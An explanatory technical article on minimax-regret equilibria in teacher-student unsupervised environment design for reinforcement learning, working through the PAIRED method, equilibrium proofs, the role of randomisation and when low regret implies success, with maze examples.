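# Robustness guarantees of minimax-regret equilibria in teacher–student environment design

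## What game do the teacher and the student play?

Reinforcement-learning agents are programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn reward. Ordinarily, a developer decides in advance which tasks an agent will practise on and how often it will meet each one. In unsupervised environment design, a second program, called the teacher, makes those choices while the agent, called the student, trains. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the framework. One of the paper's examples is a robot that must learn in simulation to pick objects out of a warehouse bin. A developer can easily specify that the objects may lie anywhere in the bin, stacked or not, but will find it much harder to specify how often each arrangement will occur. If the developer guesses wrong, the robot trains on a different mix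 of arrangements from the one it will meet in the warehouse.

The method is attractive partly for practical reasons and partly because of a theorem. Informally, the theorem is that, under certain conditions, the student's shortfall on its worst task is as small as any policy could make it.

### A task with blanks in it

The game is defined on an underspecified partially observable Markov decision process, or UPOMDP. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, write it as a tuple ⟨A, O, Θ, S, P_S, P_O, R, γ⟩. The student takes actions from A, and each action moves the task from one state in S to another with probabilities P_S. The student receives observations from O, which depend on the state through P_O, and rewards according to R. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Everything in the tuple is standard except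 Θ, the set of parameters that the developer left free.

Fill in the parameters with one value θ and the result is a level: a single, fully specified environment. In a maze task θ fixes the walls, the goal and the starting square, while the rules of movement and the reward for reaching the goal stay the same on every level. Θ is then the level space, and it can be enormous. The teacher in the mazes of Dennis and colleagues has 169 free tiles on which to place the student, the goal and up to 50 walls, which allows well over 10^40 mazes. (Their definition also lets θ change at every time step, for instance as a varying force on a robot's joints. A level is then the whole sequence of settings.)

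The student does not observe which θ it is in. In those mazes it sees a five-by-five patch of tiles and the direction it is facing, so two mazes that differ only around a distant corner look identical until it gets there. Its policy π therefore takes its history of observations and actions and returns a probability for each possible next action.

The return U_θ(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π on level θ:

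U_θ(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r_t ]

where r_t is the reward at time t. Regret compares that with the best return anyone could have had on the same level:

Regret_θ(π) = max over π′ of U_θ(π′) − U_θ(π)

Regret is never negative, and it is zero when the student does as well as possible. The comparison is harsh because the maximum can fall on a different π′ for each level, so the student is compared on every maze with a policy that can act as if it had memorised that maze. When levels look alike for too long, no single policy can match the best policy on every level, so some regret is irreducible.

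### Three levels and three teachers

The teacher chooses a probability distribution Λ over the level space. The support of Λ is the set of levels to which it gives non-zero probability. Which levels the teacher includes in the support depends entirely on its own reward, as a level space of three mazes can illustrate.

Dennis and colleagues give their maze agents a reward of 1 − 0.9 × M/T for reaching the goal, where M is the number of steps taken and T is the number allowed, and zero for failing. This example uses T = 250 and no discounting. An open room takes 25 steps, so its best return is 0.91, which the student already achieves. A solvable maze takes 100 steps, so its best return is 0.64, but the student reaches the goal only one time in eight and averages 0.08. In the last maze, walls block off the goal, so every agent scores zero. The three right-hand columns show how likely each kind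 of teacher is to propose the level.

| Level | Best return | Student's return | Regret | Teacher minimising return | Teacher sampling uniformly | Teacher maximising regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Solvable maze | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Sealed maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

The teacher that minimises return proposes the sealed maze, where the student can learn nothing. If the student never got through the solvable maze, its return would be zero in both and this teacher might propose either. But once the student sometimes gets through, its return in the solvable maze rises above zero, so the teacher stops proposing that maze just as it becomes useful. Dennis and colleagues saw something close to this with a simulated hopping robot whose teacher could apply torques to its joints. Once the return-minimising teacher had its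 full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training.

Uniform sampling, called domain randomisation, includes the solvable maze, but two thirds of the training goes to levels from which the student can learn nothing more. The waste can be worse in a realistic level space, because randomly placed walls seldom form anything like a corridor.

The teacher that maximises regret proposes the solvable maze every time. It ignores the room because the student has mastered it, and the sealed maze because no student could do better there. Dennis and colleagues point out that the step bonus also produces a curriculum without anybody having to design one. Suppose the student fails completely on two mazes, one solvable in 50 steps and the other in 200. The regrets are 0.82 and 0.28, so the teacher proposes the easier maze first and moves to the harder one once the student has learned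 the first.

### Where the three rules come from

Each teacher corresponds to a rule for making decisions under ignorance, where the decision-maker knows the options, the possible states of the world and the outcome of each option in each state, but has no probabilities for the states. In environment design, the options are policies and the states are levels. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied these rules axiomatically, and Dennis and colleagues use his terminology to classify methods of environment design.

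Minimising return corresponds to maximin, Abraham Wald's rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, a web page about the rule, Wald adapted it from John von Neumann's theory of games by treating Nature as a hostile player. Uniform sampling corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which gives every state the same probability and selects the option with the best average payoff. Maximising regret corresponds to minimax regret, which Dennis and colleagues trace to Leonard Savage's article *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). An option's regret in a given state is the best payoff available there minus the option's own payoff, and the rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. A lecturer at TU Delft (2010) recommends the rule to elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions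 afterwards.

Maximin and minimax regret can select policies with very different payoffs. In one example from Dennis and colleagues, policy A scores 0 on each of two levels, while policy B scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximin selects A, which gives up 100 points on the first level to avoid losing 1 on the second. Minimax regret selects B because its worst regret is 1, compared with 100 for A.

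The other table has five levels. A generalist scores 75 on every level. Each of five specialists scores 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four. A specialist averages 80, so the principle of insufficient reason selects one, even though it is certain to fail on one level. Minimax regret selects the generalist because its regret is 25 on every level, while each specialist's worst regret is 100.

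That last result holds only if the student must commit to one of the six policies. If it can instead draw one of the five specialists at random at the start of each episode, its expected return is 80 and its regret is 20 on every level. This random choice is better than the generalist by minimax regret, even though it fails outright one time in five on every level, because regret is a difference between expected returns, which can hide how often the student fails.

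The correspondence between teachers and decision rules extends beyond these three pairs. For finite tasks, Dennis and colleagues prove that almost any sensible ranking of deterministic policies matches the ranking by expected return under some teacher that adapts its levels to each policy. If one policy's worst outcome is better than another's best, the ranking must not place the first below the second. It must also rank policies equally if they are certain to produce the same outcome. The result does not favour regret over other decision rules.

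Savage later turned against minimax rules. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) listed them among the "ill-founded" devices of frequentist statistics and gave personal probabilities the central role. A developer with trustworthy probabilities for the levels might reasonably agree with him and train on levels drawn from those probabilities. Dennis and colleagues concede that environment design may be unnecessary where the designer has an accurate model of the test environment, as in some games. Minimax regret is meant for cases like the warehouse, where the designer can list what might happen but doesn't know how often.

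### The game and the claim

The table of three mazes assumed a fixed student. In training the student changes too, and the teacher and student play a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The student chooses π and the teacher chooses Λ. The teacher's payoff is the student's expected regret over levels drawn from Λ, and the student's payoff is the negative of that. The best possible return on a level does not depend on the student, so the student lowers its regret on that level by raising its return.

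A teacher plays a pure strategy if it always proposes the same level and a mixed strategy if it randomizes over several. A student likewise plays a mixed strategy if it randomizes among policies. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (π, Λ) of a student policy and a teacher's distribution over levels from which neither player gains by changing only its own choice. This means that no other policy has lower expected regret against Λ, and no other distribution yields higher expected regret against π.

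The five-level table has an equilibrium in which the teacher proposes each level with probability one fifth and the student plays the lottery over specialists. Every specialist has an expected regret of 20 against this teacher and the generalist has 25, so the student cannot get below 20. The teacher cannot get above 20, because every level yields a regret of 20 against this student. The smallest worst-case regret that any mixture of the six policies can achieve is also 20. This is the minimax value, written R*, and a policy that attains it is a minimax-regret policy.

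The general claim is that this was no coincidence. If (π, Λ) is a Nash equilibrium of the regret game, then

max over θ in Θ of Regret_θ(π) = R* = min over π′ of max over θ in Θ of Regret_θ(π′)

Dennis and colleagues use the minimax theorem for zero-sum games to prove the minimax-regret guarantee for PAIRED, their training method. Samvelyan (2024, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*) and Beukman and colleagues repeat it for regret-based methods in general. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger version, in which the student can solve every solvable level if the rewards meet extra conditions.

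Even the weaker version rests on three assumptions. The first is that training reaches an equilibrium. Every finite game has at least one, which is why Beukman and colleagues restrict their proofs to finite, discrete tasks, but they also say that learning is not guaranteed to reach one.

The teacher's reward also has to be the true regret, and calculating that requires knowing the best possible return on each level. Samvelyan calls exact regret generally intractable, and practical methods use substitutes. PAIRED, for instance, trains a second agent, the antagonist, and uses its return in place of the best possible return. When the antagonist plays badly, the teacher maximises something other than the true regret.

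Finally, the teacher must be able to propose every level in Θ. At equilibrium it may give most levels zero probability, and the bound still covers them because the teacher would gain by switching to any level with regret above R*. If the generator cannot draw a certain maze, the teacher cannot switch to it, so the student's regret on that maze can exceed R* at equilibrium. The bound also doesn't cover any arrangement of the warehouse bin that the developer left out of Θ.

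## Why does equilibrium make the student's policy minimax-regret?

The proof that a student at equilibrium has the smallest possible worst-case regret takes three lines. It is harder to determine whether an equilibrium exists, and whether a practical method such as PAIRED corresponds to the two-player game in the proof.

### The proof

Write G(π, Λ) for the student's expected regret when it plays π and the teacher draws levels from Λ:

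G(π, Λ) = E over θ ~ Λ of Regret_θ(π)

Let (π*, Λ*) be a Nash equilibrium, also called a saddle point because the student cannot lower G, and the teacher cannot raise it, by changing strategy alone.

Start with the equilibrium student's worst level:

max over θ of Regret_θ(π*) = G(π*, Λ*)

The right-hand side is an average of regrets, so it cannot exceed the worst of them. It also cannot be smaller, because if some level had regret above G(π*, Λ*), the teacher would gain by proposing that level every time. This would contradict the equilibrium condition that Λ* is the teacher's best response. The argument assumes that the teacher can put all its probability on any one level.

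Now hold the teacher at Λ* and let the student switch to any other policy π:

G(π*, Λ*) ≤ G(π, Λ*)

This is the student's half of the equilibrium: π* is a best response to Λ*, so no other policy has lower expected regret there. The last line uses neither player's best response, only the fact that an average cannot exceed its largest term:

G(π, Λ*) ≤ max over θ of Regret_θ(π)

Together, the three lines show that the worst regret of π* is no greater than that of π. Since π could be any policy, π* is a minimax-regret policy and G(π*, Λ*) equals R*. If the game has several equilibria, they all have this value.

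The argument above does not use the minimax theorem that Dennis and colleagues cite. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version in which each player may fall slightly short of its best response. When both shortfalls are zero, that version reduces to this one.

### Why both players may have to randomise

Two T-shaped mazes from Beukman and colleagues serve as a test case. In each, the student walks up a corridor to a junction. The goal is on the left in one maze and on the right in the other, and the student sees nothing beforehand that distinguishes them. The student earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing.

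A student that always turns left has regret 0 in the maze with the goal on the left and regret 2 in the maze with the goal on the right. The teacher's best response is to propose only the maze with the goal on the right. But then the student does better by always turning right, and the teacher switches to the other maze, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium.

If the student tosses a fair coin at the junction, its expected return is 0 and its regret is 1 in both mazes, so the teacher can't increase regret by favouring either maze. If the teacher proposes the two mazes equally often, the student's expected regret is 1 however it chooses a turn, so it can't reduce its regret by abandoning the coin. These two strategies therefore form an equilibrium, and R* is 1.

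The student does not need to randomise when it can tell from the start which level it is in. It can then follow the best policy for each level, which makes R* zero. Such a student is in equilibrium with any teacher, because its regret is zero on every level.

### When does an equilibrium exist?

The proof starts from an equilibrium and would be true but useless in a game that had none. For finite games, existence follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to a finite set of fully observed tasks with finitely many states and actions, a known reward function and a fixed number of steps. The student then has only finitely many deterministic policies d. If it plays each with probability σ(d), its expected regret is

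G = Σ_d Σ_θ σ(d) Λ(θ) Regret_θ(d)

This is an ordinary payoff table with one row per policy and one column per level. G is linear in the student's probabilities and in the teacher's, as the theorem requires.

Kleine Buening and colleagues note that for every lottery over deterministic policies, there is a single policy that chooses its actions at random and behaves identically, so the student does not have to draw a deterministic policy at the start of each episode. That policy must remember the episode so far, because its later actions have to fit the deterministic policy it appears to have drawn. A student without memory may not be able to match the lottery. The theorem also does not cover a student confined to deterministic policies, and Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that the game then generally has no equilibrium.

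A game with infinitely many levels can lack an exact equilibrium even when both players randomise. Suppose a robot must load fuel before a trip of unknown length. There is no penalty for extra fuel and no limit on trip length or tank size, and the return is 1 if the fuel lasts and 0 otherwise. However the robot chooses its load, the teacher can find a trip so long that the robot almost certainly runs out, so the worst-case regret is 1. But if the teacher has to commit to a distribution first, the robot can load enough fuel for almost every trip and bring its expected regret arbitrarily close to 0. At an equilibrium these two values would be equal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the difference between them the minimax gap, and a game with a positive gap has no exact equilibrium. A maximum trip length would remove the gap here, because the robot could load enough fuel for the longest trip.

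Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, give conditions that rule out such gaps. The level space must be compact, which for a list of numerical settings means that each setting has a limited range that includes its endpoints. Regret must also be bounded and, for each policy, change continuously with the level. Under these conditions the two values are equal and some policies come arbitrarily close to that shared value, but there may be no policy that attains it exactly.

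The continuity assumption can fail even in simple environments. Suppose θ is the width of the only doorway between a robot and its goal. A policy that never leaves the first room has zero regret while the doorway is too narrow for the robot, but its regret jumps as soon as the robot would fit. The equality might still hold in such cases, but this theorem does not establish it.

The question has become more pressing as level spaces have grown. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a single language model writes training environments as Python programs and also learns to act in them. Its reward for designing an environment is an estimate of regret, the gap between its returns with and without a hint. The paper describes the space of programs as unbounded, so the finite theorem does not apply directly, although a cap on program length would make the space finite. Because the same weights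 play both roles, an update that improves the model's designs may also change how it acts in them, whereas a Nash equilibrium concerns what each player could gain by changing its own strategy alone.

### Training on return instead of regret

The game pays the student the negative of its regret, but most students train on the ordinary reward of the task. At equilibrium this makes no difference. Writing U*_θ for the best possible return on level θ, expected regret splits into two parts:

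G(π, Λ) = E over θ ~ Λ of U*_θ − E over θ ~ Λ of U_θ(π)

Only the second part depends on the student's policy. Against any fixed teacher, a student that maximises return therefore has the same best responses as one that minimises regret, so the game has the same equilibria. With a return-maximising student, the game is no longer zero-sum, because the two payoffs add up to the average best return, which the teacher can change. The proof still works because it uses only the players' best responses. In Samvelyan's equilibrium condition for MAESTRO, a method for training agents in competitive games, the student maximises expected return over the level distribution that maximises regret.

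The teacher has no such freedom: if it ignored the best possible return, it would simply be minimising the student's return.

The two student rewards can also behave differently during training, before the players reach best responses. Dennis and colleagues tried both in PAIRED. To train an agent on regret, they took the other agent's best return over several attempts, spread it evenly over the time steps, and subtracted it from the agent's reward. Agents trained on the ordinary reward learned to solve mazes with longer paths. Dennis and colleagues suspect that regret is too noisy a signal, since it varies with the luck of another agent that the learner can neither observe nor influence. But the settings they chose for their tests on unfamiliar mazes trained both agents on regret, so the experiments don't show which reward is better.

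### PAIRED has three players

In PAIRED the teacher is split in two. A generator builds the level, and the antagonist plays it alongside the student, which Dennis and colleagues call the protagonist. With π^P for the protagonist's policy and π^A for the antagonist's, the measured regret is

U_θ(π^A) − U_θ(π^P)

The generator and the antagonist both receive this amount as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. The three-line proof covers two players, so it does not apply directly to this three-player game.

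Dennis and colleagues close the gap by assuming, in their Theorem 2, that the three strategies are in equilibrium and that the generator and antagonist are *jointly* a best response to the protagonist, meaning they could not gain even by changing their strategies together. The two can then be treated as one player who chooses a level and a policy for playing it. That player's best choice is the level where the protagonist's regret is highest, with an optimal policy for that level, so the measured regret equals the true worst-case regret. The game has two players again, and the protagonist's policy is minimax-regret.

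A complication arises when the merged player has to randomise. Its mixed strategies are distributions over pairs of level and policy, so the antagonist's policy can depend on the level that the generator drew. In the T-mazes, the pair earns 1 on average against the coin-tossing student only if the antagonist always turns towards the goal. An antagonist that sees only what the student sees cannot match its turns to the goal in this way. If it randomises independently of the generator, their best response to the coin is to always use one maze and one turn, and the student then learns to make the same turn. In the T-mazes, no equilibrium with independent randomisation meets the condition of Theorem 2. Dennis and colleagues motivate their measure with an antagonist trained to optimality in one fixed environment, which would solve the problem, but their algorithm trains a single antagonist across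 all the levels that the generator proposes.

The appendix to the same paper considers what happens without joint best responses. According to Theorem 10, in any equilibrium of the three players, the protagonist's return is at least as high as the antagonist's on every level. The protagonist could make the measured regret zero by copying the antagonist, so at equilibrium the measured regret is at most zero. The generator can't increase the measured regret by switching levels, so the measured regret is at most zero on every level.

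This is a much weaker result, because the antagonist may perform poorly. Suppose there are two levels, a room with a red floor and one with a blue floor, and an agent sees the colour at once. Solving a room earns 1 and failing earns 0. Both agents solve the red room and fail the blue one, and the generator always proposes the red room. The table shows what happens if one or more players change their strategies, assuming that an agent that learns to solve the blue room can still solve the red one.

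| Change | Measured regret | Protagonist's true worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Protagonist learns the blue room | 0 | 0 |
| Antagonist learns the blue room | 0 | 1 |
| Generator proposes the blue room | 0 | 1 |
| Antagonist learns the blue room and generator proposes it | 1 | 1 |

No player can improve its reward by changing its policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the two agents have equal returns on both levels, as Theorem 10 allows. Yet the protagonist fails one room even though a single policy can solve both, so R* is 0 while the protagonist's worst-case regret is 1. The generator gains nothing by proposing the blue room until the antagonist can solve it, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve it until the generator proposes it. Both would have to change together to improve their rewards.

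Dennis and colleagues conclude from Theorem 10 that a capable antagonist would be enough to produce a minimax-regret protagonist without any coordination. This is true if "capable" means optimal on every level, because the protagonist must then also be optimal on every level. But when regret is irreducible, no single antagonist can be optimal on every level.

Dennis and colleagues also tried two variants of PAIRED without a fixed antagonist. One used populations of agents and generators, and measured regret as the best agent's return minus the population's average return. The other had two agents and treated whichever was currently doing better as the antagonist. Both learned to solve less complex mazes than the original and did worse on unfamiliar ones, although they still solved some hard mazes that agents trained by domain randomisation could not. Dennis and colleagues took this as a sign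 that coordination matters. Coordination may matter, but the variants also changed how regret was calculated, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

### The least favourable prior

The opponent's strategy Λ* can also be read as a prior, meaning beliefs about which level the student will face. Under this reading, the equilibrium student is a Bayesian that does as well as possible on average given those beliefs.

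Λ* is the prior under which doing as well as possible leaves the most regret. Against any other distribution Λ, a student that plays its best response has no more regret than π* would have. And π* has no more regret against Λ than against Λ*, because Λ* is the teacher's best response. Against Λ* itself, no student can get below R*. Hence

max over Λ of min over π of G(π, Λ) = R*

Statisticians call Λ* the least favourable prior. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) gives the same equality for a finite set of possible environments: the best achievable worst-case regret equals the best achievable average regret under a worst-case prior. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) presents worst-case priors as one answer to an old difficulty with Bayesian methods, that somebody has to specify the prior. Minimax regret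 is therefore closer to Savage's later views than his rejection of it might suggest. The equilibrium student also maximises expected return under a probability distribution, but this distribution comes from the structure of the game and nobody has to believe it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues calculated such a prior for a choice between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. Regret was highest when the prior gave the player as little basis as possible for telling the machines apart. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst prior they found was the same for both machines and close to uniform, with slightly more weight on chances near 0 and 1.

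A best response to Λ* is not necessarily minimax-regret, which makes the Bayesian reading easy to misuse. In the T-mazes, always turning left is a best response to a teacher that proposes each maze half the time. Its expected regret is 1, the same as for tossing a coin, but its worst-case regret is 2. Every fixed prior has some deterministic policy among its best responses, so a developer who froze the teacher at Λ* and trained a new student to optimality could easily end up with a policy of this kind. The coin-tossing policy differs because the teacher also cannot increase its regret by proposing different levels.

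Kleine Buening and colleagues observed the difference in small, randomly generated tasks with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps. They trained one policy jointly with the prior, as an approximate minimax solution, and others as best responses to the uniform prior and to the worst-case prior they had found. The jointly trained policy was the most robust overall across six test priors. However, the set of possible tasks was infinite, and they had no guarantee that the solution was close to an equilibrium.

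## What does the guarantee ensure on each level?

At equilibrium the student's worst-case regret is R*, so its regret on any single level is at most R*:

Regret_θ(π*) ≤ R* for every θ in Θ

Regret is the best possible return U*_θ minus the student's own, so this ceiling on regret is also a floor under return:

U_θ(π*) ≥ U*_θ − R*

The minimum average return guaranteed on a level is the best return possible there minus R*. If R* is 0.2, the student must average at least 0.7 on a level where the best return is 0.9, but only 0.1 where the best return is 0.3. On a level where returns range from 0 to 0.2, the minimum is 0, so every policy meets it.

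The student's regret is exactly R* on every level that the teacher proposes at equilibrium, as Beukman and colleagues note. The average regret over those levels is R* and none of them can exceed it, so none can fall below it. On the other levels in Θ, regret can be anything from zero to R*. The guarantee does not bound regret on levels that the developer left out of Θ.

How much the ceiling is worth therefore depends on the size of R*, which depends in turn on what the student can observe.

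### When one policy is best everywhere

If a single policy achieves the best possible return on every level, its worst-case regret is zero, so R* is zero. The equilibrium student must then also achieve the best possible return on every level, though it may behave differently from that policy.

Beukman and colleagues tested this case with six tiny levels. In each one, the student makes an observation, chooses action A or B, and the episode ends. The right action earns 0.1, 0.7 or 1, depending on the level, and the wrong action loses the same amount. Every level has its own observation, so the student can always tell which level it is in and learn the right action for it. The teacher's reward was the student's exact regret, which fell to zero on all six levels. Having so few levels, all distinguishable, made the conditions as favourable as they could be.

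A student can sometimes avoid regret without knowing which level it is in. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) separates uncertainty about the state of the world from uncertainty about what to do. An agent can avoid regret completely if some action is optimal in every state it considers possible. For example, two mazes that differ only behind the goal look the same to the student all the way there, and the same route is best in both. Regret becomes unavoidable when levels look the same but require different actions.

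### When hidden information forces a compromise

Irreducible regret is regret that no single policy can remove from all levels at once, because the student cannot tell the levels apart in time to act differently on each. The best policy for one level removes the regret there but increases it on another.

With two levels and two actions the amount is easy to calculate. Let the wrong action cost Δ₁ on level 1 and Δ₂ on level 2, and let the student choose the right action for level 1 with probability q. Its regret is (1 − q)Δ₁ on level 1 and qΔ₂ on level 2. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

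R* = Δ₁Δ₂ / (Δ₁ + Δ₂)

For an agent that has probabilities p₁ and p₂ for the two cases, *Hilbert States* gives the lowest expected cost as the smaller of p₁Δ₁ and p₂Δ₂. The agent can achieve this without randomising, by taking the action with the lower expected cost. This cost is highest when p₁Δ₁ equals p₂Δ₂, and it is then Δ₁Δ₂ / (Δ₁ + Δ₂) again. The probabilities that meet this condition are the least favourable prior for this small game.

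Beukman and colleagues also describe a version of their six-level game in which the levels are paired, and the two levels in a pair share observations. The payoffs are unchanged, but the right action is A on one level of each pair and B on the other. The table applies the formula to each pair.

| Levels that look alike | Cost of the wrong action | Lowest worst-case regret for the pair | Probability of A that achieves it | Probabilities of A that keep regret at or below 1 |
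|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.2 and 1.4 | 0.175 | 0.875 | 0.29 or more |
| 3 and 4 | 1.4 and 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.71 or less |
| 5 and 6 | 2 and 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 only |

R* is 1 for the whole game because levels 5 and 6, which are hard and ambiguous, allow nothing lower. The guarantee therefore only limits regret to 1 on the other four levels too, although the student could do much better there. On level 1 this limit rules out nothing, since even the wrong action gives a regret of only 0.2. On level 2 it rules out the worst behaviour, but the student may still choose the right action as little as 29% of the time, which gives an average return of −0.3 when the best possible is 0.7.

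R* alone doesn't distinguish a student that fails from one that is merely slow, because irreducible regret can come from either. Suppose a maze forks into two corridors of 20 steps each, with the goal at the end of one, and the student can only find out which by walking to the end. With the maze reward of 1 − 0.9 × M/T, a limit of T = 250 steps and no discounting, walking straight to the goal earns 0.928, while trying the wrong corridor first takes 60 steps and earns 0.784. A student that picks its first corridor at random reaches the goal every time, yet its regret is 0.072 in both mazes and no policy can guarantee less. In the T-mazes, where the episode ends after one turn, the irreducible regret of 1 means the student fails half the time.

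### When does low regret imply success?

A developer will usually care less about regret than about whether the robot picks up the object. Theorem 1 of Dennis and colleagues connects the two. It divides outcomes into successes, with rewards between S_min and S_max, and failures, with rewards between F_min and F_max. There are four conditions:

- Every success earns more than any failure, so F_max < S_min.
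- The gap between the classes is wider than the range of successes: S_max − S_min < S_min − F_max.
- The gap is also wider than the range of failures: F_max − F_min < S_min − F_max.
- Some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

If all four hold, a minimax-regret policy also succeeds on every level where success is possible.

Let C be the gap S_min − F_max, and take a policy that succeeds on every solvable level. On a solvable level, both it and the best policy succeed, so its regret is at most S_max − S_min, which is less than C. On an unsolvable level, both fail, so its regret is at most F_max − F_min, which is also less than C. Its worst-case regret is therefore below C, so a minimax-regret policy's must be too. But a policy that fails on a solvable level earns at most F_max there, while the best policy earns at least S_min, so its regret is at least C. A minimax-regret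 policy therefore succeeds on every solvable level.

The two payoff tables used earlier to compare the decision rules also accompany the theorem, and they show that maximin and uniform averaging lack this property. In both tables, payoffs from 75 to 100 are successes and payoffs from −1 to 0 are failures. The gap between the two classes is therefore 75, and the ranges within them are 25 and 1, which is well within the theorem's conditions.

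In the two-level table, only the first level is solvable, and maximin selects the policy that fails there.

In the five-level table, uniform averaging selects a specialist, although the generalist, policy A, would have succeeded on all five levels. No other weighting of the levels selects A either. On each level, four of the five specialists earn 100 and the fifth earns 0, so their expected returns average 80 under any distribution over levels. At least one specialist therefore has an expected return of 80 or more, which is higher than A's 75.

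### A student that can randomise

The argument about weights also applies to minimax regret, because an equilibrium student is a best response to the teacher's distribution over levels. If, for every distribution, some specialist beats policy A, then A is never a best response and cannot be part of any equilibrium of the regret game. Yet A is the only one of the six policies that always succeeds, and minimax regret selects it when the student must commit to one of them.

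The equilibrium student instead plays the lottery over specialists, which has a regret of 20, compared with 25 for A. Mixing in some of A would not help. If the student plays A with probability a, its regret averaged over the five levels is 20 + 5a. Its worst regret is at least this average, so the minimum is at a = 0. The only minimax-regret student in this game therefore fails one time in five on every level, even though a policy that never fails is available.

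The proof's step from failure to regret does not hold when the student randomises. A deterministic policy that fails on a solvable, deterministic level has regret equal to the full gap C. A student that fails on such a level one time in five has regret of only C/5, because a randomising player's regret is an average. *A double oracle approach for minmax regret optimization problems with interval data* (2016) defines regret this way for optimisation problems with uncertain costs, weighting the regret of each solution in each scenario by the probability that the two players choose them.

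This effect was already known in game theory. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two travellers separately claim compensation for identical lost luggage, and the lower claim sets the payout for both, with a small bonus for whoever made it. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (2008) calculates that the single claims with the lowest regret, from 96 to 100, each have a regret of 3, and that some mixtures of claims have less. It also notes that a regret-minimising mixture can include actions whose own regret is not minimal. The five-level table is an extreme case, since every specialist in the mixture has a worst-case regret of 100.

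Minimax regret with randomisation is a different problem from minimax regret without it, and *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014) formulates them separately. Theorem 1 applies to the deterministic problem. The equilibrium argument generally needs a student that can randomise, so a developer cannot combine the two results to conclude that an equilibrium student succeeds on every solvable level.

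A weaker conclusion survives. Assume that each level is deterministic, so that no attempt can earn more than U*_θ, and let f be the student's probability of failure on a solvable level. Each failure loses at least U*_θ − F_max compared with the best policy, so the student's regret is at least f times that amount. Since its regret is also at most R*,

f ≤ R* / (U*_θ − F_max)

The right-hand side is always below 1 under the conditions of Theorem 1, so the student succeeds at least some of the time on every solvable level. In the five-level table the bound is 20/100, which equals the student's failure rate. The bound can be much looser elsewhere. For example, if successes earn between 0.6 and 1 and failures earn 0, the conditions hold, but R* could be as high as 0.4. On a level whose best return is 0.6, the bound on the failure rate would then be 2/3.

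The difficulty disappears if every success earns the same reward and every failure earns the same lower reward. A policy that succeeds wherever possible then has zero regret, so R* is zero. If levels are deterministic, the equilibrium student must therefore succeed on every solvable level at every attempt, even if it randomises.

### The reward in the grid mazes

The mazes in which Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED do not meet the conditions of their Theorem 1, which requires the gap between the lowest reward for success and the reward for failure to be larger than the range of rewards for success. Reaching the goal earns nearly 1 for a very short path and 0.1 on the last permitted step, while failure earns 0. The gap is therefore 0.1, and the range is about 0.9.

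The failed condition matters even if the student cannot randomise. Suppose there are two mazes and two policies, with returns inside the range of this reward:

| Policy | Short maze | Long maze | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Hasty | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |

The careful policy solves both mazes, but minimax regret selects the hasty one, because failing the long maze gives a regret of only 0.2, while solving the short maze slowly gives a regret of 0.4. With this reward, a student can incur more regret by solving an easy level slowly than by failing a hard one.

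Randomisation can cause failures on the easy level as well. Suppose the corridors of the forked maze are 50 and 110 steps long, and the limit is still 250 steps. A student that tries the short corridor first always reaches the goal, after 50 steps if the goal is there and 210 if it is at the end of the long one. A student that tries the long corridor first runs out of time whenever the goal is in the short one, because it would need 270 steps.

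| First corridor | Regret if the goal is in the short corridor | Regret if the goal is in the long corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 0.36 |
| Long | 0.82 | 0 |

Always trying the short corridor first solves both mazes, with a worst-case regret of 0.36. The student can reduce that to about 0.25 by trying the long corridor first 31% of the time. This mixture is the minimax-regret policy. It fails in the easier maze 31% of the time but saves steps in the other.

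If R* were zero, the width of the gap would not matter. The student would earn the best possible return in every maze, which means taking a shortest path to the goal wherever one exists. But regret in these mazes compares the student with an agent that already knows the way. Beukman and colleagues, for example, calculate the best return from the shortest path between the starting square and the goal. A student that sees only a five-by-five patch of tiles cannot follow that path in every maze, because it sometimes has to search. Adding mazes to the level space cannot lower R*, so a single pair of mazes that forces a search is enough to make it positive.

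The bound on failures then becomes R*/U*_θ, which is weakest in the mazes with the longest paths. The table gives the highest failure rate that the ceiling would permit at different path lengths if R* were 0.25 and T were 250.

| Shortest path | Best return | Highest permitted failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 0.91 | 27% |
| 100 steps | 0.64 | 39% |
| 200 steps | 0.28 | 89% |
| 230 steps | 0.17 | 100% |

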